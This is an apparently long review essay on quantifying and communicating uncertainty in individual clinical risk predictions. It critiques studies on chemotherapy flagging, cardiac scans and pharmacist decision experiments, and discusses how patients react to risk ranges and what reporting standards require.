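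The usual bias correction moves the prediction in the opposite direction. The bootstrap models' mean prediction is 0.051 − 0.047 = 0.004 below the original model's, so one assumes that the original model's prediction is below the true risk by a similar amount and adds 0.004. This gives 2 × 0.051 − 0.047 = 0.055, and the man should have the biopsy after all. The same reflection turned percentile intervals into basic intervals for the lasso. The mean of a posterior is the right number to act on if the prior and the model are right. The mean of a bootstrap distribution can't be used in the same way because it includes any bias in the procedure.

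This doesn't establish that 0.055 is correct. Bias corrections add noise, and only the outcomes of other men with similar predictions could show which figure is best calibrated. The choice of figure hardly matters for this man. The expected benefit of a biopsy is 0.001 if his risk is 0.051, −0.003 if it is 0.047 and 0.005 if it is 0.055. Under the bootstrap distribution, learning his actual risk would have an expected benefit of about 0.007, more than any of these. Riley and colleagues say that such reversals are most likely when the estimate is close to the threshold, which is where a wrong choice does the least harm.

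### Flagging patients who start chemotherapy

Several studies use uncertainty to sort patients into those a computer can classify and those a person should look at. Fanconi, de Hond and colleagues (2023), in *A Bayesian approach to predictive uncertainty in chemotherapy patients*, did this with the records of 8,439 people at a cancer centre. Of these, 15.5% had an emergency visit or hospital admission within 30 days of starting chemotherapy. The best model was a Bayesian logistic regression on 760 variables, with a prior that pulls most weights close to zero. Its AUROC on held-out patients was 0.807, compared with 0.806 for an ordinary lasso.

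They set the threshold at 0.16, roughly the share of patients who had an event (Riley and colleagues give it as 0.2). If 0.16 was within one standard deviation of a patient's mean risk, they considered the patient too uncertain to classify automatically. This flagged 28% of patients, or 46% when they used 95% credible intervals instead. Across other thresholds and interval definitions, the share flagged ranged from 7% to 72%.

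The share of patients flagged depends heavily on choices unrelated to the patients. The threshold is also arbitrary. A threshold of 0.16 implies that missing one patient who will need emergency care is as bad as giving extra support to about five who won't, and we can't tell from the event rate whether doctors or patients would agree.

Fanconi and colleagues intend clinicians to review the flagged patients. Their data were historical and no clinician reviewed anyone, so the study can't show whether reviewers would have decided better than the model. A reviewer helps only by knowing something that the 760 variables leave out. Fanconi and colleagues cite a randomised trial in radiotherapy, in which giving more care to patients with high predicted risks reduced emergency visits and admissions. That trial is evidence for acting on predicted risks, but it doesn't show that holding some predictions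 back for review helps.

Deferring can also reduce the benefit of extra support. For a patient with a mean risk of 0.20 and a standard deviation of 0.065, the range is 0.135 to 0.265, so the rule flags the patient. Extra support now has an expected benefit of 0.04/0.84 = 0.048. Learning the true risk would add at most 0.013. If the review takes two weeks and the patient gets no support in the meantime, much of the 0.048 is lost, because the events to be prevented all happen within 30 days. It would be better to start support at once and review the patient as well, with the option of stopping.

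### Who gets flagged

Riley and colleagues expect less precise predictions for people who are poorly represented in the development data. Thomassen and colleagues call this a paradox, because patients with unusual characteristics have the most to gain from a personal prediction.

Fanconi and colleagues found a median standard deviation of 6.5 percentage points for Black patients, 4.6 for Asian patients and 3.9 for White patients. They suggest that the higher figure for Black patients may be due to their small number, 233 or 2.8% of the total.

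Judging by their table, this seems to be only part of the explanation. The standard deviation of a risk r is roughly r(1−r) times that of its log-odds, so it is larger for groups at higher risk. In the study, 22% of Black patients had an event, compared with 14% of White patients. If the model were equally sure of everyone's log-odds, and each patient had the average risk of their group, the standard deviation would still be 1.4 times as large for Black patients. The actual ratio was 1.7. Other groups fit the same pattern. Prostate cancer patients were one of the smallest groups, with 569 people, but they had the most certain predictions, and only 2% had an event. Patients with stage IV cancer were the largest group by stage, but their predictions were less certain than those for earlier stages, and 21% had an event.

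Comparing groups by the standard deviation of the risk therefore mixes how little data the model had on a group with how ill the group is. Comparing them on the log-odds scale would come closer to isolating the effect of limited data.

Greater uncertainty leads to more flags only for patients whose risk is near the threshold. With a mean risk of 0.21 and a threshold of 0.16, a patient with a standard deviation of 0.065 would be flagged and one with a standard deviation of 0.039 would not. Whether a flag helps depends on what follows it. If a nurse phones the same day, the group with less certain predictions gets more attention. If flagged patients wait or get no extra support by default, that group, which also has the higher event rate, has its care delayed more often.

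### A heart scan for uncertain patients only

In *A new method of modeling the multi-stage decision-making process of CRT*, Larsen, Zhao and colleagues (2024) used uncertainty to decide which patients need another test. Cardiac resynchronisation therapy (CRT) uses an implanted device to coordinate the heart's two main pumping chambers. It costs over $60,000 per patient, and 30% to 40% of patients do not respond. A nuclear scan of the heart may help predict who will respond, but it adds expense and radiation.

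A staged model combined two ensembles of logistic regressions with elastic-net penalties, each regression fitted to a random part of the training data. The first ensemble used clinical facts and an electrocardiogram, and the second also used the scan. The model used the second ensemble only if the first ensemble's predictions for a patient varied too much. The data came from 218 people who had already received both the scan and the device, 121 of whom had responded.

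| Strategy | AUROC | Accuracy | Share of patients needing a scan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scan nobody | 0.70 | 0.64 | 0% |
| Staged | 0.75 | 0.71 | 53% |
| Scan everybody | 0.77 | 0.69 | 100% |

Larsen and colleagues conclude that the staged model reduced the need for scans without sacrificing performance. But the differences between the three strategies were not statistically significant, so the data also can't show that the scan helps at all. It would be fairer to compare the staged model with scanning a random half of the patients, which should give an AUROC of about 0.735, midway between the other two strategies. The staged model's 0.75 is hardly better, and its advantage in accuracy, 0.71 against 0.69, amounts to about four patients.

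The rule was also unstable. Larsen and colleagues set its cut-offs on 20 patients, chose among the versions on another 20 and tested the result on about 22. They repeated this ten times with different splits. In a quarter of the splits, at most 5.7% of patients needed the scan, and in another quarter at least 77.3% did. A hospital that adopted the rule might end up scanning almost nobody or most of its patients, depending on which 40 patients were used to develop it.

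A deeper difficulty is that the disagreement within the first ensemble reflects uncertainty in the weights for age, heart rhythm and so on, which the scan does not reduce. The size of the disagreement also depends on the fraction of the data that each regression receives, which the developers tuned for performance, so it has no fixed meaning as a standard error. To find the patients whose prediction a scan would change, one could train a model directly on the difference between the two ensembles' predictions.

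### Whether models should abstain

Kompa, Snoek and Beam (2021) argue in *Second opinion needed* that medical models should be able to abstain when uncertainty is high, as a doctor might ask a colleague. That leaves open what the patient gets instead. *CURE-AI*, a framework from 2026, ties each kind of uncertainty to an action, such as obtaining missing data, accepting natural variation, following the protocol, checking again later or handing the case to a person. The list is sensible, but it is a design proposal that has not been tested in a trial.

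Zitnik Lab's *Act or Defer* uses labelled patients from the hospital where the model will run to choose, for each possible action, a set of new patients among whom the expected share of errors stays below a limit such as 5%. The model acts for these patients and defers the rest. The method is a form of conformal prediction, so it does not rely on a risk interval being accurate. But keeping errors below 5% does not necessarily maximise expected benefit. At a treatment threshold of 0.10, treating someone with a risk of 0.20 is right even though there is an 80% chance that they don't need it.

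In *Clinical AI tools must convey predictive uncertainty for each individual patient*, Banerji, Chakraborti and colleagues make the broadest claim for conveying individual uncertainty. They argue that tuning a tool for average accuracy leaves no good answer when a patient asks "Are you sure?". They recommend conformal prediction, which would produce a list of possible diagnoses for a patient with a headache. A long list would be a sign to the doctor that more information is needed, and developers can give serious conditions extra weight so that they are more likely to be listed.

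In *Loving, hating, and sometimes misinterpreting conformal prediction for medical decisions*, Jessica (2024) objects that the method doesn't do what Banerji and colleagues promise, because its coverage guarantee holds on average or within chosen groups, not for each patient. The list of possible diagnoses it produces is still useful for a patient with a headache, since each entry suggests something to rule out. But for a yes/no outcome such as death, the method doesn't tell the doctor which side of a threshold the patient's risk is on.

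Riley and colleagues cite the statisticians Michael Kattan and Thomas Gerds as opponents of presenting uncertainty around risks. Kattan and Gerds argue that a risk of 0.3 already means nobody knows whether the patient will be one of the 30 in 100, and that a second layer of uncertainty may only complicate the conversation. If a patient must choose today and has no other estimate, the expected-benefit formula supports Kattan and Gerds, provided that the 0.3 is a well-calibrated mean. The formula does not justify leaving the interval out of a paper, because reviewers and guideline committees have to decide whether anyone should use the model at all. Riley and colleagues want them to treat very wide intervals as a sign that the model is at high risk of bias.

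## What happens when clinicians and patients are shown the interval?

The disagreement between Riley and colleagues and Kattan and Gerds is partly about how people react to an interval. Researchers have tested this mostly with small groups and simulated cases, and have usually measured trust or worry. There seems to be no published trial in routine care that compares clinicians' decisions with and without a bootstrap, Bayesian or Gaussian process interval for a patient's risk. In the closest experiment, researchers asked pharmacists to check pills.

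### Fifty predictions for a bottle of pills

In *Effect of Uncertainty-Aware AI Models on Pharmacists’ Reaction Time and Decision-Making*, Lester, Rowell and colleagues (2025) recruited 30 American pharmacists for an online simulation. For each check, the pharmacists compared a photograph of a filled bottle with a reference image and accepted or rejected the bottle. Each made 100 checks alone and 100 with advice from a Bayesian neural network, which used Monte Carlo dropout to make 50 predictions per photograph.

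Half the pharmacists, chosen at random, saw only four checkboxes, which were all green if the network recommended accepting the bottle. The other half also saw a histogram of the 50 predicted probabilities, which had a tall green peak when the predictions agreed and was spread out flat when they did not. The table gives the share of correct decisions.

| Bottle and advice | Decisions per advised group | No advice | Checkboxes only | Checkboxes and histogram |
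|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right pills, network accepts | 900 | 94.6% | 99.2% | 94.1% |
| Right pills, network rejects | 240 | 94.6% | 81.2% | 86.2% |
| Wrong pills, network rejects | 330 | 81.2% | 91.8% | 96.1% |
| Wrong pills, network accepts | 30 | 81.2% | 76.7% | 83.3% |
| All bottles | 1,500 | 91.3% | 93.1% with histogram, 94.2% without | |

Across all bottles, pharmacists who saw the histogram were slightly less accurate (93.1%) than those who saw only checkboxes (94.2%). Lester and colleagues nevertheless conclude that the histogram protected pharmacists against bad advice to accept the wrong drug. They base this on two bottles, each judged by 15 pharmacists per group. The histogram group made 25 correct decisions out of 30 (83.3%), and the checkbox group made 23 (76.7%).

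The larger differences suggest that the histogram made pharmacists more cautious in general, since they rejected more of the right pills as well as more of the wrong ones. In signal detection theory, d′ measures how well someone can tell two kinds of case apart, separately from how readily they reject. It comes out at about 3.0 for the checkbox group and 3.1 for the histogram group, compared with 2.5 for pharmacists working alone. The advice made pharmacists better at telling wrong pills from right ones, but the histogram added almost nothing to that and had much the same effect as lowering the threshold for rejecting a pill.

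Whether that is worthwhile depends on how common errors are. In the experiment, 24% of bottles held the wrong pills, whereas Lester and colleagues estimated that dispensing errors affect 1.5% of prescriptions in American community pharmacies. If pharmacists behaved the same way at that rate, showing them the histogram would lead them to catch about 0.7 more errors per 1,000 prescriptions and reject about 29 more correct bottles. A pharmacy might accept 44 needless checks to stop one wrong drug, but it could achieve a similar tradeoff by telling pharmacists to be stricter.

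The histogram group also decided faster, by 0.3 to 1.9 seconds depending on the type of case. These pharmacists were about seven years younger on average, which might explain some of the difference. Tsai, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Effect of Artificial Intelligence Helpfulness and Uncertainty on Cognitive Interactions with Pharmacists*, tracked the eyes of the same 30 people and found that showing uncertainty made them look at the photographs for longer, which is hard to reconcile with the faster decisions.

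In *The Effects of Presenting AI Uncertainty Information on Pharmacists' Trust* (Kim, Marshall and colleagues, 2025), the same pharmacists rated their trust after every check. Trust at the end was higher in the histogram group, with a reported P value of 0.04. That value matches the reported test statistic (1.854 with 28 degrees of freedom) only if the test was one-sided. A two-sided test gives about 0.07.

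The effects on trust were clearer. With the histogram, trust rose more when the network correctly accepted a bottle and fell more when it wrongly accepted one. A developer would hope for both changes, but trust also fell when the network correctly rejected a bottle. The pharmacists learned after every check whether they had been right. A doctor who acts on a ten-year risk of heart disease gets no such feedback, so would have far less chance to learn when a wide interval deserves attention.

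### Doctors, scans and sepsis

More trust in a prediction is good only if the prediction is reliable. In *Deep learning segmentation with uncertainty quantification for spinal tuberculosis*, nine physicians made 270 assessments of the outlines a network drew around infected tissue on spinal scans. When they could see the network's uncertainty, their average trust rose from 3.2 to 3.8 out of 5, and average review time fell from 45.2 to 38.6 seconds. Trust rose most among junior doctors, from 2.8 to 3.7.

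The physicians also rated the outlines higher, 3.7 instead of 3.4. If the outlines were equally good in both conditions, the display made them look better. Neither average shows that the physicians trusted good outlines more than bad ones.

*Explainable Uncertainty Estimation for Reliable Medical AI* (2026) came closer to testing that. Five medical experts looked at a model's classifications of blood cells and its uncertainty scores, then saw an explanation of the uncertainty and reported whether their confidence had changed. Their confidence rose when the classification was correct and the uncertainty low, and fell when the classification was wrong and the uncertainty high.

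When the model made a wrong prediction with high certainty, the results were mixed. Some experts became more confident in the wrong answer because the explanation agreed with their own reasons for doubt. Doctors most need a warning about these errors, but an uncertainty estimate gives none. Networks often make such errors when they receive corrupted hospital records.

A sepsis display may suit clinicians better because they can act on the uncertainty. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking Human-AI Collaboration in Complex Medical Decision Making*, first interviewed six clinicians about the sepsis alert in their hospital's record system, which gives a risk score and warns staff when the score passes a threshold. The clinicians described the alert as useless or even a competitor, partly because it gave a conclusion at the end of their reasoning without helping with the reasoning itself.

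Zhang and colleagues then built SepsisLab, which displays a patient's risk of sepsis now and over the next few hours, with a range around each estimate. It also lists the missing laboratory tests that would narrow the range most. As with the Gaussian process at Duke, the uncertainty comes partly from missing information about the patient, so a clinician can respond to a wide range by ordering a test. Six clinicians tried the prototype and expressed a strong interest in using it. They did not treat patients with it, so the study doesn't show whether it would lead them to order better tests.

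In *Investigating How Clinicians Form Trust in an AI-Based Mental Health Model*, clinicians thought that violin plots, which draw a whole distribution as a shape, communicated a model's predictions well. But they thought the system would also need to notify them when to trust it and when not to. Such notifications need a cut-off, and in the chemotherapy study the share of patients flagged depended heavily on which cut-off was chosen.

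Showing doctors an interval may have little effect on their decisions, because showing them the risk itself changes few decisions. In *Using cancer risk algorithms to improve risk estimates and referral decisions*, Kostopoulou, Arora and Pálfi (2022) gave 157 British GPs 20 descriptions of patients with possible symptoms of bowel cancer. The GPs said how inclined they were to refer each patient, then saw an algorithm's risk score and could change their answer. Their inclination changed 26% of the time, but they reversed their decision only 3% of the time.

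If showing an interval raised that 3% to 4%, a trial would need about 5,300 decisions in each arm to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, and more than that because each GP makes many decisions. None of the experiments with pharmacists or physicians was near that size.

### Does a range make patients worry?

The experiments on the public are older and mostly concern cancer. *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science* reviews a series of them by Paul Han and colleagues. In focus groups with 48 American adults, most people found a personal colon cancer risk of "between 5% and 13%" more worrying than one of "9%", though some felt the opposite or saw no difference.

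Follow-up experiments gave people either a single figure or a range, in words or as a bar graph. The range raised people's worry and their sense of their own risk when it was given in words, but lowered both when it was shown on the graph. A further experiment showed no significant difference between words alone and words with a graph.

Han, Klein and colleagues (2011), in *Communication of uncertainty regarding individualized cancer risk estimates*, conclude that the effects of communicating uncertainty depend on personality as well as format. According to *Guidance on Communication of Uncertainty in Scientific Assessments*, less optimistic people worried more. The guidance also describes an experiment by Johnson and Slovic in which people took a lower limit of zero as a sign that the government could be wrong and the true risk higher. The effect was small, but a calculator that rounds a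 lower limit of 0.001 to 0% could cause the same reaction.

Perceiving a higher risk is a mistake in this case. By the expected-benefit argument, someone whose risk is 9%, with a range from 5% to 13%, should make the same choice today as someone whose risk is known to be 9%. If a person would accept a test at a risk of 10%, and describing the range in words makes their risk feel higher than that, the display has changed their decision for a bad reason.

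But these experiments don't show what effect a good display would have. Han and colleagues replaced the single figure with a range, whereas the CRASH calculator shows both. A reader who sees only "5% to 13%" has to guess which number in the range to go by, and a worried reader may pick 13%.

Hearing about a doctor's uncertainty can reassure people as well as worry them. In *To what extent should doctors communicate diagnostic uncertainty with their patients?*, people compared videos in which a doctor said more or less about the uncertainty of a diagnosis. Some found the fuller explanation reassuring because it suggested that the doctor had been thorough, while others were worried by hearing about unlikely but frightening diagnoses. The explanations were spoken, so the study doesn't show how the same people would respond to a numerical interval.

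### What patients ask for

Riley and colleagues discussed the question with patient and public groups, who generally wanted to know how uncertain their own predictions were. In a group representing people with Ewing sarcoma, a rare cancer that usually starts in bone, one member recalled a consultant saying that a patient had a 70% chance of survival, and wondered how reliable that figure could have been. This person thought an interval might have led to different treatment and would have helped the family weigh the benefits of treatment against its side effects.

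The doubt is reasonable for a rare cancer. If the 70% had come from 50 similar patients, its 95% interval would run from about 57% to 83%. The same group member called telling patients about a model's uncertainty "ethically mandatory", but accepted that some patients would not want to know, especially if only one treatment was available.

These were conversations with people who had volunteered to advise researchers, and such people may want more information than most patients. People's reactions to information can also differ from what they say they want. In the focus groups and experiments on cancer risk, people who had not asked for a range worried more when shown one.

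The International Patient Decision Aids Standards, which guide the design of leaflets and tools for patients facing a choice, therefore advise caution. They say that uncertainty about a risk may be "psychologically aversive and difficult to understand" and that the best way to communicate it is not yet settled. A 2007 review by Politi, Han and Col found that patients' and physicians' responses may depend on their characteristics and values and on how the uncertainty is communicated. Han worked on both the review and the cancer experiments, so they are not fully independent.

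Riley and colleagues want every model to come with the uncertainty of its predictions, but they do not recommend that doctors always pass it on. They also suggest that patients who hear that a prediction is precise could trust it more, feel less anxious and be more likely to keep to a treatment. That is plausible, but the evidence they present does not test it, and it would apply only to patients with narrow intervals. A patient with an interval from 0.08 to 0.58 would learn that the prediction is imprecise.

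The case for showing the interval is stronger for clinicians than for patients, because clinicians can use its width to decide how much weight to give the model relative to other evidence. But no experiment described here gave clinicians a second estimate and tested whether they combined the two better when shown an interval.

### Which calculators show an interval

Most calculators leave the interval out. *What Is My Cancer Risk?* examined 47 websites that gave the public an estimate of their cancer risk. Only 21 provided any number, and slightly more than half stated at least once that the estimate was uncertain. Such a general statement applies equally to every user, so a person with unusual characteristics can't learn from it that their estimate is less reliable.

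*Communicating uncertainty in cancer prognosis* (Harrison, Han and colleagues, 2019) reviewed 222 online tools for patients and clinicians, which produced 772 estimates. Nine in ten gave the chance of an outcome as a number, such as a 10% chance of survival. Only 14% described any uncertainty in that number, mostly with a word such as "about" or "up to". Twenty-two tools, or one in ten, gave a confidence interval or a range. The review covered only cancer.

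Riley and colleagues found the same inconsistency in head injury models, where CRASH gives an interval and IMPACT does not. They think developers still generally ignore the uncertainty in predicted risks.

### Uncertainty about the model and about the patient

Reporting standards could change this, but a request for "uncertainty" can mean two things. A confidence interval around a model's C statistic shows how precisely researchers have measured the model's overall ability to rank patients by risk. A risk interval shows how much one patient's predicted risk might vary. The first can be very narrow while the second is very wide. For example, the 200 intensive-care networks that Dusenberry and colleagues trained had nearly the same AUROC but predicted widely different risks for some patients.

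Riley and colleagues cite two papers from GRADE, a system for rating the certainty of medical evidence. One covers certainty about a model's calibration and the other certainty about its discrimination, and both are properties of groups. Riley and colleagues argue that information about the uncertainty of individual predictions would also help reviewers who use PROBAST, a tool for judging whether a prediction study is at risk of bias.

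They also want papers that present new models to report the uncertainty of individual predictions alongside calibration, discrimination, clinical usefulness and the information set out in TRIPOD+AI, the reporting guideline for prediction models. They hope developers will routinely release what others need to calculate an interval for a new patient.

The distinction between uncertainty about overall performance and uncertainty about one patient's prediction also matters to regulators of medical devices. A manufacturer could test a device on 20,000 people, report a tight confidence interval around its sensitivity, and still sell a display that gives a doctor a single number, with no interval, for a patient unlike any of those tested. A rule that requires only the precision of overall performance would allow this.
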